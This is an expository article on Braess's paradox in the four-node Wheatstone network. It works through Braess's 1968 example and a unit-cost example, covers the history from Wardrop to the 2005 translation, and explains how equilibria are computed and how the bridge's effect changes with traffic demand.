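# The Wheatstone network and Braess's paradox: when an added link slows every traveller

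## The four-node network and Braess's 1968 example

Braess's paradox is that adding a link to a congested network can lengthen every traveller's journey, even though nobody has to use the new link and the number of travellers stays the same. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the effect in 1968, using a network of four junctions and five one-way roads. Traffic engineers, economists and computer scientists still work with that network, partly because every larger network in which the effect can arise contains the same pattern.

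The effect depends on travellers choosing their own routes. Each takes the quickest route, but a route's travel time depends on how many others take it. A planner judging a new road therefore learns little from how fast it would be in today's traffic, and has to work out where the traffic will settle once the road is open.

### The network and its name

The network is a diamond with the origin o at the left corner, the destination d at the right, a node u at the top and a node v at the bottom. Links 1 (o to u) and 2 (u to d) form the upper path, and links 4 (o to v) and 5 (v to d) form the lower path. Link 3, the bridge, runs from u to v and creates a third route, the zigzag path o-u-v-d, which consists of links 1, 3 and 5. The paradox arises because the zigzag path shares its first link with the upper path and its last link with the lower path. Moreira and Zverovich (2026) number the links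 in the same way in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, but in Braess's own paper the bridge is link 5.

The economist Igal Milchtaich, in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (2006), calls this the Wheatstone network, after an electrical circuit of the same shape. In the circuit, four resistors form the sides of the diamond, a battery connects two opposite corners, and a galvanometer, which detects current, connects the other two. When the resistances satisfy R1 × R5 = R2 × R4, no current flows through the galvanometer, so an experimenter who knows three of the resistances can calculate the fourth. Samuel Hunter Christie devised the circuit in 1833, but few people knew of it until Charles Wheatstone described it in a lecture in 1843, according to National MagLab's *Wheatstone Bridge*. Wheatstone called it a "differential resistance measurer" and, as Kenyon College's *Wheatstone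 Bridge* also records, gave Christie full credit, but the circuit came to be named after Wheatstone.

### Flow, cost, equilibrium and optimum

The demand, Q, is the amount of traffic per unit of time that must go from o to d. A flow is a division of that demand among the three paths. If U, L and Z are the amounts on the upper, lower and zigzag paths, then U + L + Z = Q, and the load on each link is the sum of the amounts on the paths that use it. Link 1 carries U + Z, link 2 carries U, the bridge carries Z, link 4 carries L, and link 5 carries L + Z.

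The travel time on a link is usually assumed to be an affine function of its flow, so link i takes a_i + b_i x when it carries a flow of x. Here a_i is the time on an empty road, b_i is the extra time that each further unit of flow adds, and neither is negative. The time on a path is the sum of the times on its links. The model describes steady traffic, with no rush hour and no queues that spill back from one road to the next.

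Travellers in this model form a continuum, which Milchtaich describes as an idealisation of a very large population in which each person has almost no effect on the others. A driver considering another route can therefore take the present travel times as given.

An equilibrium is a division of traffic in which every used path takes equally long and no unused path is quicker. Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, write this as the single condition that any path carrying flow takes no longer than any other path. When the condition fails, some drivers can save time by switching, so the traffic has not yet settled. The optimum is the division with the lowest average travel time, which a controller would choose if they could assign every driver a route. Transport researchers usually call these two states the user equilibrium and the system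 optimum.

Braess's paradox at a given demand means that the equilibrium travel time is higher with the bridge open than with it closed.

### Braess's example, worked through

Braess gave links 1 and 5 a travel time of 10x, links 2 and 4 a travel time of 50 + x, and the bridge a travel time of 10 + x, and set the demand at 6. Links 1 and 5 are short roads that clog easily. Links 2 and 4 are long roads where traffic adds little to the travel time. Braess attached no units to the numbers, but the travel times can be read as minutes and the flows as thousands of cars an hour.

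With the bridge closed, the upper path takes 10U + 50 + U = 50 + 11U minutes, and the lower path takes 50 + 11L. The times are equal only when each path carries 3 drivers. Every driver then spends 30 minutes on the short road and 53 on the long one, 83 in all.

When the bridge opens, nobody is on it yet, so the zigzag path takes 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes. In *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, his slides for a 2006 lecture, Braess summed up the driver's view at this moment as "You save 13. – Later, however!"

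Drivers begin to switch. Suppose that Z units have moved to the zigzag path, half of them from each of the old paths. Links 1 and 5 now carry 3 + Z/2 each, and links 2 and 4 carry 3 − Z/2. Adding up the link costs gives

- 83 + 4.5Z minutes on the upper and lower paths,
- 70 + 11Z minutes on the zigzag path.

Both times rise as drivers switch, but the zigzag path's time rises faster. The two times are equal when 83 + 4.5Z = 70 + 11Z, so Z = 2. At the new equilibrium, each of the three paths carries 2 units, and every driver takes 92 minutes.

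| Link | Cost | Flow, bridge closed | Minutes | Flow, bridge open | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (o to u) | 10x | 3 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 (u to d) | 50 + x | 3 | 53 | 2 | 52 |
| 3 (bridge) | 10 + x | – | – | 2 | 12 |
| 4 (o to v) | 50 + x | 3 | 53 | 2 | 52 |
| 5 (v to d) | 10x | 3 | 30 | 4 | 40 |

In *The Braess Paradox*, Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) reach the same answer by setting the three path costs equal and solving for the flows. Every driver's trip is now 9 minutes longer, an increase of about 11 percent, even for those who never use the bridge. No driver can save time by switching paths alone, since the other two paths also take 92 minutes. If all the drivers agreed to stay off the bridge, their trips would take 83 minutes again, but the zigzag path would again take 70, giving each driver a reason to break the agreement.

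The result also holds when each car's effect on travel times is counted. With six cars, three on each old path, every journey takes 83 minutes. The first car to switch to the new path cuts its time to 81 minutes. Its time would be 70 if it added no delay, but it adds 10 minutes on the short road it joins and 1 on the bridge. A second car, from the other old path, then cuts its time from 93 minutes to 92 by switching. After that, no car can gain by moving, and there are again two cars on each path, each taking 92 minutes.

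### The unit example

A simpler set of numbers produces the same effect. Links 1 and 5 each take time x to cross, where x is the load on that link. Links 2 and 4 each take 1 at any load, the bridge takes 0, and the total demand is 1. With the bridge closed, half the traffic takes each path, and every trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

With the bridge open, a traveller at u can choose link 2, which always takes 1, or the bridge followed by link 5, whose travel time equals its traffic. Link 5 carries at most the total demand of 1, so the bridge is never slower, and it is quicker whenever some traffic is not using link 5. The same reasoning at the origin favours link 1 over link 4. All the traffic therefore takes the zigzag path, which takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The empty upper and lower paths would also take 2, so nobody gains by switching back.

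The unit example is appealing mainly because its numbers are easy to check. It also shows that the paradox does not depend on time spent on the bridge, since here the bridge takes no time to cross and the whole loss occurs on links 1 and 5. Travel time rises by a third, which is more than in Braess's example and the most that affine costs permit in any network. But the unit example is less realistic, because of its instant bridge and two roads that never slow down under any load. The paradox does not need these extremes. Braess's numbers are clumsier, but every road in his network slows down as its traffic grows, the bridge takes time to cross, and all three paths stay in use after it opens.

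### Why the bridge slows everyone

Drivers compare their own travel times and ignore the delay they cause others, which economists call an external cost. This delay is easy to calculate in Braess's example.

With flows measured in thousands of cars an hour, suppose one car switches from the upper path to the zigzag path just after the bridge opens. It stays on link 1, so nothing changes there. Its departure from link 2 saves each of 3,000 cars a thousandth of a minute, or 3 minutes in total. Its arrival on link 5 delays each of 3,000 cars by a hundredth of a minute, or 30 minutes in total. The driver saves 13 minutes but adds a net 27 minutes to the other drivers' travel time. Nobody on link 5 could notice a delay of a hundredth of a minute, and the driver who caused it has no reason to think about it. A car that switches from the lower path causes the same delay on link 1.

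In the unit example, the first driver to switch gains 0.5 and the drivers on link 5 lose a total of 0.5, so the switch does no net harm. But as links 1 and 5 fill up, each driver who switches gains less and the others lose more. The last driver to switch gains nothing, and the others lose a total of 1.

Before the bridge opened, drivers also ignored the delays they caused one another, but this did no harm because the two paths were alike. A car added as much delay to others on the upper path as on the lower, so the even split that selfish drivers arrived at was also the optimum. The bridge upsets this balance by letting a driver use both of the roads that clog and neither of the roads with room to spare. In Braess's example, drivers who stay on the upper path then lose 10 minutes to extra traffic on link 1 and save only 1 minute on the emptier link 2.

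### In what sense it is a paradox

The effect involves no contradiction. Braess's own web page at Ruhr-University Bochum, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, describes it as "not a real paradox but only a situation which is counterintuitive", and explains that an equilibrium and an optimum are different things.

An extra option cannot hurt a single decision-maker with full information, or a controller who routes all the traffic. If the bridge is no use, the controller leaves it empty, so the optimum with the bridge is never worse than the optimum without it. The bridge can still make the equilibrium worse, because nobody chooses the equilibrium, which is only the point at which individual drivers stop switching routes.

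People often compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. The unit example fits well, since the zigzag path is never slower than the alternatives. Milchtaich gives a version in which the zigzag path is strictly quicker at any flow. Links 1 and 5 and the bridge each take 1 + 6x minutes, and links 2 and 4 each take 15 + 2x, where x is the fraction of all traffic on the link. Everyone takes the zigzag path and needs 21 minutes; with the bridge closed, everyone would need 20. The travel time also falls to 20 minutes if the bridge stays open but deteriorates until it takes 15 + 2x minutes, because drivers then abandon it.

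Braess's 1968 example fits the comparison less well, because no path in it is best regardless of what others do. If all 6 units of traffic took the zigzag path, each driver would need 136 minutes, and a driver who switched back to the upper path would need only 110. Traffic therefore settles into a mixture of paths.

Another difference is that a prisoner's dilemma has one fixed set of options, while Braess's paradox compares two. Milchtaich gives an example of a dilemma without the paradox. Visitors to a seaside town choose between the same two beaches on Saturday and Sunday. The inconvenience of travel and crowding is 2x at the near beach and 2 + x at the far one, where x is the fraction of visitors who go to that beach. Everyone goes to the near beach on both days, for a total inconvenience of 4 each, although they could reduce it to 3.5 by taking turns. This is a prisoner's dilemma with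 very many players, but it isn't Braess's paradox because closing a beach or charging for entry would not make everyone better off. Selfish choices can also waste time in many road networks where removing a road would only make things worse.

### From Wardrop to the 2005 translation

The idea that traffic spreads over routes until their travel times are equal predates traffic engineering. *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) traces the study of route choice under congestion back to Kohl in 1841, followed by the economists Pigou in 1920 and Knight in 1924, who considered two roads between two places.

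The usual reference is *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), by the British researcher J. G. Wardrop. In discussing how to judge a future road improvement, Wardrop proposed two criteria for dividing traffic among routes: equal journey times on all the routes in use, or the lowest average journey time. He thought the equal-times criterion "quite a likely one in practice" and the other more efficient. His wording required unused routes to be strictly slower than those in use, whereas the modern definition lets them tie, as they do in the unit example. Wardrop worked out the case of routes with no shared roads, and in his numerical example the two criteria gave nearly the same result. Adding a route that shares no link with the others never produces the paradox, so he could not have met it there. He wrote that the problem becomes very complicated for networks, and he only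 sketched an approach.

Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten supplied the mathematics in research they began in 1951 at the Cowles Commission in Chicago. The RAND Corporation issued their work as a report, *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955), and Yale University Press published it as a book in 1956. The three showed that the equilibrium solves a minimisation problem, though the quantity minimised is not the average travel time. The book received eight favourable reviews, but as Boyce and colleagues point out, no reviewer saw the importance of this result, and more than a decade passed before researchers took it up.

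Nagurney and Boyce (2005), in their *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"*, report that a 1967 seminar by W. Knödel in Münster prompted Braess, then 29, to write his paper, and that he knew neither Wardrop's article nor the 1956 book. "Lucky for me!" he commented in the 2006 slides. He had just moved from theoretical physics to mathematics and wanted to study Knödel's algorithm, and he needed an example that would show the difference between equilibrium and optimum.

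The example also exposed a fault in a numerical method of the time, which sent traffic into the network in small portions, each along the path that was then shortest. At a demand of 20, the method puts its early portions on the zigzag path, which carries no traffic at the true equilibrium, and using smaller portions does not correct the error. Braess presents the method as someone else's recent suggestion and uses the example to show that it fails, although Nagurney and Boyce treat it as his own proposal.

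Because Braess worked alone, his vocabulary differs from the one now in use. The English translation, *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), calls the equilibrium a "critical flow". Braess judged a division of traffic by the travel time on its slowest used path instead of the average travel time, a standard he later called the democratic criterion. At a demand of 6, both measures give the same optimum, with 3 units on each of the old paths. At a demand of 2, Braess's optimum sends everyone along the zigzag path at 52 minutes, while the lowest average, about 51.7, requires roughly 0.3 units of traffic to spend 68.6 minutes on the outer paths so that the rest can travel in 48.6. Braess asked whether anybody can be expected to accept a long drive for the sake of the mean, and left the decision to traffic planners. His criterion has the advantage that no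 driver is ever worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium, but later work nearly always uses the average.

Braess published the paper in German, in the journal *Unternehmensforschung*. English-speaking researchers learned of it from a short 1970 article by J. D. Murchland, which connected it to the work of Beckmann and his co-authors and mentioned a road closure in Stuttgart as a possible real case. Studies over the next decade mostly stayed with Braess's own network, as Taguchi observed in *Braess' Paradox in a Two-Terminal Transportation Network* (1982).

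A full translation did not appear until November 2005, in *Transportation Science*. Braess had asked Anna Nagurney of the University of Massachusetts Amherst for help, and Tina Wakolbinger, an Austrian doctoral student there, worked on it with them, according to the Virtual Center for Supernetworks' page *The Braess Paradox*. By 2005 computer scientists had found that the same equations describe data taking the quickest route through the internet, and many of them wanted to read the original.

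## Finding the equilibrium at a given demand

To judge whether a bridge helps, a planner needs to find the equilibrium with the bridge closed and the equilibrium with it open. Both were easy to find in Braess's example because the upper and lower paths have the same travel time when they carry the same traffic, so drivers divide evenly between them. Few real networks are so symmetric, and the planner generally does not know in advance how drivers will divide, or even which paths they will use.

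### Trial and error

Travel times depend on the flows, and the flows depend on the travel times. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, a graduate textbook, break this circle by guessing which paths drivers will use and then testing the guess:

1. Choose a set of paths, and suppose that drivers use these and no others.
2. Write the travel time of each chosen path in terms of the path flows.
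3. Set these times equal, require the flows to add up to the demand, and solve for the flows.
4. Check the answer. If a path has a negative flow, drop it from the set. If a path outside the set is quicker, add it. In either case, go back to step 2.

In Braess's example, adding up the link costs gives these times:

- upper path: 50 + 11U + 10Z
- lower path: 50 + 11L + 10Z
- zigzag path: 10 + 10U + 10L + 21Z

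Suppose the demand is 6 and the planner guesses that drivers use only the upper and zigzag paths. Then L = 0 and U + Z = 6, and the two times are equal when 50 + 11U + 10Z = 10 + 10U + 21Z. The solution is U ≈ 2.17 and Z ≈ 3.83, with a travel time of about 112 minutes on both paths. Both flows are positive, but the empty lower path would take only 50 + 38.3 = 88.3 minutes, so a driver could save almost 24 minutes by switching to it. The guess is therefore wrong, and the planner adds the lower path to the set of paths assumed to be in use.

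If all three paths are used, the upper and lower paths take equal time only when U = L. Setting their time equal to the zigzag time then gives U = L = Z = 2, and every path takes 92 minutes. No flow is negative and there is no unused path to check, so this is the equilibrium.

A guess can also fail by including too many paths. At a demand of 20, the same three equations give a flow of about −7.7 on the zigzag path. A path cannot carry negative flow, so the planner drops the zigzag and solves again, which puts 10 units on each of the old paths at 160 minutes. The empty zigzag path would take 210 minutes, so no driver would gain by switching to it, and these flows are the equilibrium.

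### The seven patterns of used paths

Three paths can form only seven non-empty sets, so a planner can try them all quickly. In *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network*, Zverovich and Avineri solved all seven for arbitrary affine costs.

| Paths in use | Empty links | What drivers do |
|---|---|---|
| Upper only | 3, 4, 5 | Everyone takes the upper path, and neither the lower path nor the bridge would save time. |
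| Lower only | 1, 2, 3 | Everyone takes the lower path, and neither the upper path nor the bridge would save time. |
| Zigzag only | 2, 4 | Everyone crosses the bridge, and the old paths are no quicker even when empty. |
| Upper and lower | 3 | Drivers divide at the origin, and nobody crosses the bridge. |
| Upper and zigzag | 4 | Everyone starts on link 1. At u, some take link 2 and others take the bridge and link 5. |
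| Lower and zigzag | 2 | Everyone finishes on link 5. Some reach v by link 4, others by link 1 and the bridge. |
| All three | none | Some drivers cross the bridge, and others stay on each of the old paths. |

When the bridge is empty, the flows are the same as if it were closed, so opening it changes nobody's travel time. For example, if all five links have travel time 1 + x, the bridge stays empty at every demand.

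When comparing two paths, the planner can ignore any links they share. To compare the upper and zigzag paths, the planner only needs to compare link 2 with the bridge and link 5 combined. To compare the lower and zigzag paths, the planner only needs to compare link 4 with link 1 and the bridge combined.

The patterns that combine the zigzag path with just one old path never arise in Braess's example, where the old paths are alike. They do arise in less regular networks. Zverovich and Avineri give an example with these costs:

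- link 1: 2 + 30x
- link 2: 36 + 32x
- bridge: 6 + 3x
- link 4: 40 + 8x
- link 5: 2 + 19x

At a demand of 1.125, the zigzag path would take 68.5 minutes if everyone used it, while the lower path would take about 63.4. The planner therefore adds the lower path to those in use. Drivers on both paths finish on link 5, so the two paths take equally long if their routes to v do. With L and Z as the flows on the lower and zigzag paths, this requires 40 + 8L = 8 + 33Z. Since L + Z = 1.125, L = 0.125 and Z = 1. Both paths then take about 64.4 minutes, and the empty upper path would take 68, so this is the equilibrium.

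With the bridge closed, about a third of the drivers would use the upper path, and every trip would take about 61.9 minutes. The bridge therefore adds about 2.4 minutes to each trip and leaves one of the old paths unused.

When drivers use all three paths, the flow on the bridge is

Z = [(b1 + b4)(a2 − a3 − a5) + (b2 + b5)(a4 − a1 − a3) − (b1b5 − b2b4)Q] / [b3(b1 + b2 + b4 + b5) + (b1 + b4)(b2 + b5)].

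The differences a2 − a3 − a5 and a4 − a1 − a3 are the times that a driver on empty roads would save by using the bridge instead of link 2 or link 4. In Braess's example both are 40, and the formula gives (440 + 440 − 594) / (22 + 121) = 286 / 143 = 2, as before. The load on link 1 is then

[a4 + a5 − a1 − a2 + (b4 + b5)Q + (b2 + b5)Z] / (b1 + b2 + b4 + b5),

and the other loads follow by subtraction. Setting Z to 0 in this second formula gives the load on link 1 with the bridge closed, provided that drivers then use both old paths. If either formula gives an impossible flow, the planner has chosen the wrong pattern.

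A link in these formulas can stand for a chain of several roads, in which case its *a* is the sum of their fixed times and its *b* is the sum of their *b*'s. Zverovich and Avineri also allow for outside traffic that uses one of the roads on its way elsewhere. If this traffic is fixed at *y*, it adds *b* × *y* to that road's fixed time.

### The equilibrium as a minimum

Trial and error soon becomes impractical as networks grow, because each additional path doubles the number of possible sets of used paths. The alternative is to solve the minimisation problem that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten published in the 1950s.

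The equilibrium is the division of traffic that minimises what transport researchers call the Beckmann function, or the potential. This function is the sum, over all links, of the integral of each link's travel time from a flow of 0 to the link's actual flow. If the travel time on link i is an affine function of its flow, a_i + b_i x_i, the integral for that link is a_i x_i + b_i x_i²/2.

To see why, suppose a very small amount of traffic, e, moves from one path to another. Links shared by both paths are unaffected. Each link that gains traffic adds e times its travel time to the sum, and each link that loses traffic subtracts the same multiple of its own travel time. The sum therefore changes by e times the difference between the two path times, and it falls if the new path is quicker.

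At the minimum, no move can lower the sum, so no driver can be on a path that is slower than another, which is the definition of equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium is a minimum. Travel times never fall as traffic grows, so the function is shaped like a bowl, with no dips above the bottom where the traffic could settle. Boyles and colleagues compare the function to potential energy, which a ball loses as it rolls downhill.

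The unit example makes a quick test. At a demand of 1, link 1 carries 1 − L and link 5 carries 1 − U, so the Beckmann function is

(1 − L)²/2 + (1 − U)²/2 + U + L = 1 + (U² + L²)/2.

With the bridge open, this is smallest when U = L = 0, so everyone takes the zigzag path. With the bridge closed, U and L must add up to 1, and it is smallest when U = L = 0.5. These are the same equilibria found earlier.

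Opening the bridge lowers the function's minimum from 1.25 to 1, even though the average travel time rises from 1.5 to 2. In Braess's example at a demand of 6, moving Z units from the old paths to the zigzag path, half from each, changes the function to 399 − 13Z + 3.25Z². The first driver to switch saves 13 minutes, which is why the function contains the term −13Z. The function reaches its minimum of 386 at Z = 2, where the total travel time has risen from 6 × 83 = 498 to 6 × 92 = 552.

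The Beckmann function and total travel time can move in opposite directions because the function leaves out part of the delay. The total travel time on a link is ax + bx², but the function includes only half of the second term. If drivers join the link one at a time, the function adds up each driver's travel time at the moment of joining and omits the delay each driver causes to those already there. A new link can never raise the function's minimum, since the old division of traffic is still possible, but it can raise total travel time at equilibrium.

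The equilibrium closely parallels the flow of electricity. Lu and Miller (2026), in *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*, use the principle that current through a network of resistors divides so that the power lost as heat is as small as possible. A link with travel time bx corresponds to a resistor of resistance b, and its term in the Beckmann function is half the power lost there. If no link's travel time has a fixed part, the function is half the total travel time, so the equilibrium also minimises total travel time and a new link cannot slow traffic down.

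Braess found the minimisation independently. In the paper he later translated with colleagues, he used it to prove that an equilibrium always exists when travel times are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. At least one of the seven patterns will therefore pass the check.

Braess also recognised that the method relies on any two drivers on a road delaying each other equally, which may not be true when cars share the road with trucks. For such cases, Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, recommend a variational inequality, which does not require a function to minimise. Under this condition, a flow is an equilibrium if no alternative flow would take less total time at the equilibrium's travel times.

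### Why loading traffic in portions fails

The numerical method that Braess criticised in 1968, which loads traffic in small portions onto whichever path is then quickest, seems a natural way to imitate drivers. With Braess's costs and portions of 1 unit, the calculation begins like this:

| Units loaded | Upper path, minutes | Lower path, minutes | Zigzag path, minutes | Next unit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
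| 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 | zigzag |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 31 | zigzag |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 52 | zigzag |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 73 | zigzag |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 94 | upper |
| 5 | 101 | 90 | 104 | lower |
| 6 | 101 | 101 | 114 | upper |

From then on, the planner alternates between the upper and lower paths. At a demand of 20, this puts 8 units on each of them and 4 on the zigzag path. The upper and lower paths then take 178 minutes each and the zigzag path takes 254, which is far from the equilibrium, where every trip takes 160.

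Smaller portions hardly help. As they shrink towards zero, the amount on the zigzag path approaches 40/11 (about 3.6), and the travel times approach about 176 and 250 minutes. The method places the first portions on the zigzag path while it is the quickest, and never moves them afterwards. This causes an error because the equilibrium flow on the zigzag path shrinks at higher demand. It would do no harm if equilibrium flows could only grow with demand.

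Braess made his point at a demand of 20, but the method also fails at a demand of 6. With very small portions, it again leaves about 3.6 units on the zigzag path, when the equilibrium has 2. The error at 20 could mislead a planner more seriously, because a planner who trusted the result would conclude that the bridge adds at least 16 minutes to every trip, when it makes no difference to travel times at that demand.

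Sheffi (1985), in *Urban Transportation Networks*, still covered this procedure as "incremental assignment", but classed it as a heuristic, with no guarantee of the right answer. Reliable methods also work in small steps, but they can move traffic that is already on the network. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Correa and Stier-Moses describe as the traditional choice, starts from any possible division of traffic. In each round, it finds the quickest path at the current travel times and works out what the flows would be if everyone took it. It then moves the current flows part of the way towards those flows, by the distance that minimises the Beckmann function. In the example above, the first round would take drivers off the 254-minute path. The algorithm always converges to an equilibrium, although progress can be slow near the end.

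### When the flows are not unique

If every link slows down as its traffic grows, the Beckmann function has a single lowest point, so there is only one set of equilibrium link flows. In the Wheatstone network, these link flows also determine the path flows, because link 2 carries only upper-path traffic, link 4 only lower-path traffic, and the bridge only zigzag traffic.

Links with constant travel times can allow more than one equilibrium. Suppose that link 5 in the unit example always takes 1, like links 2 and 4. At a demand of 1, everyone still starts on link 1, but a driver at u can reach the destination in a time of 1 either by link 2 or by the bridge and link 5. Any division of drivers between these two routes is an equilibrium, and every trip takes 2.

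As Verbree and Cherukuri explain, each link's travel time is the same in every equilibrium, even where the flows differ. The function must stay level between two lowest points, so every link whose flow changes must have a constant travel time over that range. A planner can therefore use any equilibrium to check whether the bridge slows traffic. Links with constant travel times don't always make the flows ambiguous. The original unit example has three such links, but the loads on links 1 and 5 determine all the path flows.

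Even when the link flows are unique, the path flows may not be. Verbree and Cherukuri show this by merging u and v in the unit example into a single node, as if drivers could cross between them instantly in both directions. Drivers can then take link 1 or link 4 to the merged node and link 2 or link 5 from there, so there are four paths.

At a demand of 2, every link carries 1 unit and takes a time of 1, so every trip takes 2. One unit of traffic might follow link 1 with link 2 while the other follows link 4 with link 5. Or one unit might follow link 1 with link 5 while the other follows link 4 with link 2, or half a unit might take each of the four paths. Counting the cars on each road would not distinguish these cases. This would be true even if every link slowed down with traffic, so the constant travel times are not the cause.

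This matters when a planner needs more than travel times. Boyles and colleagues mention identifying which neighbourhoods' drivers use a particular road and estimating pollution, which is worse near the start of a trip while engines are cold. The usual remedy is to choose the most likely path flows, assuming that drivers choose independently among equally quick paths. In the merged network at a demand of 2, this puts half a unit on each path. Boyles and colleagues know of little or no research testing the assumption directly.

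## How the effect of the bridge changes as demand rises

The comparisons so far have mostly kept demand fixed, but traffic on a real road varies through the day and grows over the years. A bridge that slows everyone at one level of demand can save time at a lower level and carry no traffic at a higher one. A planner can see this by raising demand step by step from zero, once with the bridge open and once with it closed.

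### The unit example

In the unit example, links 1 and 5 take a time equal to their traffic, links 2 and 4 always take 1, and the bridge takes no time. When demand Q is close to zero, a trip over the bridge takes almost no time, while a trip on either old path takes at least 1, so everyone crosses the bridge. Links 1 and 5 then each carry the whole demand, and every trip takes 2Q. With the bridge closed, traffic splits evenly between the two old paths and every trip takes 1 + Q/2.

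The travel time with the bridge open starts lower but rises four times as fast. The two times meet at a demand of 2/3, where both are 4/3. Above that demand the bridge slows everyone down, but drivers keep crossing it, because anyone who went back to an old path alone would lose even more time. Verbree and Cherukuri follow the example through all levels of demand:

| Demand | Flow on each old path | Flow on zigzag path | Time, bridge open | Time, bridge closed | Effect of the bridge |
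|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/3 | 0 | Q | 2Q | 1 + Q/2 | saves time |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0 | Q | 2Q | 1 + Q/2 | adds time |
| 1 to 2 | Q − 1 | 2 − Q | 2 | 1 + Q/2 | adds time |
| above 2 | Q/2 | 0 | 1 + Q/2 | 1 + Q/2 | none |

The loss is greatest at a demand of 1, where every trip takes 2 with the bridge and 1.5 without it. As demand rises from 1 to 2, the travel time with the bridge stays at 2. Drivers at u divide between link 2 and the bridge only if link 5 carries exactly 1 unit, and by symmetry link 1 must carry 1 unit too.

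When a newcomer takes the lower path and adds a car to link 5, a driver arriving at u turns onto link 2 instead of crossing the bridge, which takes a car off link 5. Links 1 and 5 carry as much traffic as before, and the bridge carries one car fewer. At a demand of 2 the bridge is empty, so no more drivers can switch from it to link 2. Travel times then rise again, just as they would if the bridge were closed.

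### Braess's 1968 example

Braess's own numbers produce the same sequence, with less extreme behaviour in the middle. At low demand everyone takes the zigzag path, and a trip takes 10 + 21Q minutes. With the bridge closed, it takes 50 + 5.5Q. Solving the equilibrium equations at several levels of demand gives:

| Demand | Flow on each old path | Flow on zigzag path | Minutes, bridge open | Minutes, bridge closed | Difference |
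|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 31 | 55.5 | −24.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 52 | 61 | −9 |
| 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 0 |
| 3.64 | 0 | 3.64 | 86.4 | 70 | +16.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 92 | 83 | +9 |
| 8 | 3.69 | 0.62 | 96.8 | 94 | +2.8 |
| 8.89 | 4.44 | 0 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 105 | 105 | 0 |

The set of paths in use changes twice as demand rises. At a demand of 40/11, or about 3.64, the old paths become as quick as the zigzag path and drivers start to return to them. At 80/9, or about 8.89, drivers stop using the bridge altogether. Below a demand of 3.64, each additional unit of demand adds 21 minutes to a trip. Between 3.64 and 8.89 it adds 31/13 (about 2.4) minutes, and above 8.89 it adds 5.5 minutes.

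The bridge lengthens trips when demand is between 80/31, or about 2.58, and 8.89. At Braess's demand of 6 it adds 11 percent to the trip time, but this is not the worst case. At 3.64 it adds 16.4 minutes to a 70-minute trip, or 23 percent.

The number of cars on the bridge does not show whether it helps drivers. The bridge carries 2 units at a demand of 2 and also at a demand of 6, but it shortens every driver's trip by 9 minutes at the lower demand and lengthens it by the same amount at the higher.

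The same table describes a morning in which traffic builds up, provided demand changes slowly enough for traffic to keep settling. Nagurney, Parkes and Daniele let demand vary over time in this way in a 2007 model of the internet. Nagurney and Nagurney report that the model has the same three phases and that its path flows change without sudden jumps.

### The range of demand in which the bridge does harm

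Eric Pas and Shari Principio showed in *Braess' Paradox* (1997) that in Braess's network the paradox occurs only within an intermediate range of demand, whose limits depend on the link costs. The limits are simple when the network is symmetric, which means that links 1 and 5 have the same cost, a1 + b1x, and links 2 and 4 have the same cost, a2 + b2x. The bridge then does harm when

2(a2 − a1 − a3) / (3b1 − b2 + 2b3) < Q < 2(a2 − a1 − a3) / (b1 − b2),

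provided that a2 is greater than a1 + a3 and b1 is greater than b2.

The lower limit is the demand at which a trip takes equally long when everyone uses the zigzag path and when the bridge is closed:

2a1 + a3 + (2b1 + b3)Q = a1 + a2 + (b1 + b2)Q/2.

The upper limit is the demand at which an empty zigzag path would be exactly as slow as the old paths, with half the traffic on each:

2a1 + a3 + b1Q = a1 + a2 + (b1 + b2)Q/2.

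In Braess's example, a2 − a1 − a3 is 50 − 0 − 10 = 40, so the lower limit is 80 / (30 − 1 + 2) = 80/31 and the upper limit is 80 / (10 − 1) = 80/9. In the unit example, a2 − a1 − a3 is 1, and the limits are 2/3 and 2. Both pairs of limits match the tables.

The upper limit divided by the lower one is 3 + 2(b2 + b3)/(b1 − b2), so it is always at least 3. If the bridge in a symmetric network starts to slow travellers at 1,000 cars an hour, it keeps slowing them until traffic reaches at least 3,000. The unit example has the smallest possible ratio. Widening the bridge, which reduces b3, raises the demand at which harm begins but doesn't change the upper limit, because no one uses the bridge at that level of demand.

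### Breakpoints and what they reveal

In both examples, the graph of travel time against demand is made of straight segments joined end to end. Verbree and Cherukuri show that this is true of every network with affine costs, one origin and one destination. The set of quickest paths changes at finitely many levels of demand, called breakpoints. Between consecutive breakpoints, the equilibrium travel time is an affine function of demand, and so are the path flows if they are unique.

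Because the costs are affine, the equations for equal travel times are linear as long as the same paths remain in use. Suppose drivers use the same paths at demands of 4 and 6. Averaging the two sets of flows gives a division of traffic for a demand of 5. Each path's travel time is then the average of its times at 4 and 6, so the paths in use are still equally quick and no other path is quicker. The average is therefore an equilibrium, and drivers use the same paths at 5.

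A pattern of used paths therefore cannot disappear and come back later. The Wheatstone network has seven possible patterns, so it can have at most seven intervals between breakpoints. The unequal network that Zverovich and Avineri studied has four. Drivers use only the zigzag path up to a demand of about 0.97, the zigzag and lower paths up to about 1.31, all three paths up to about 8.59, and only the two old paths above that.

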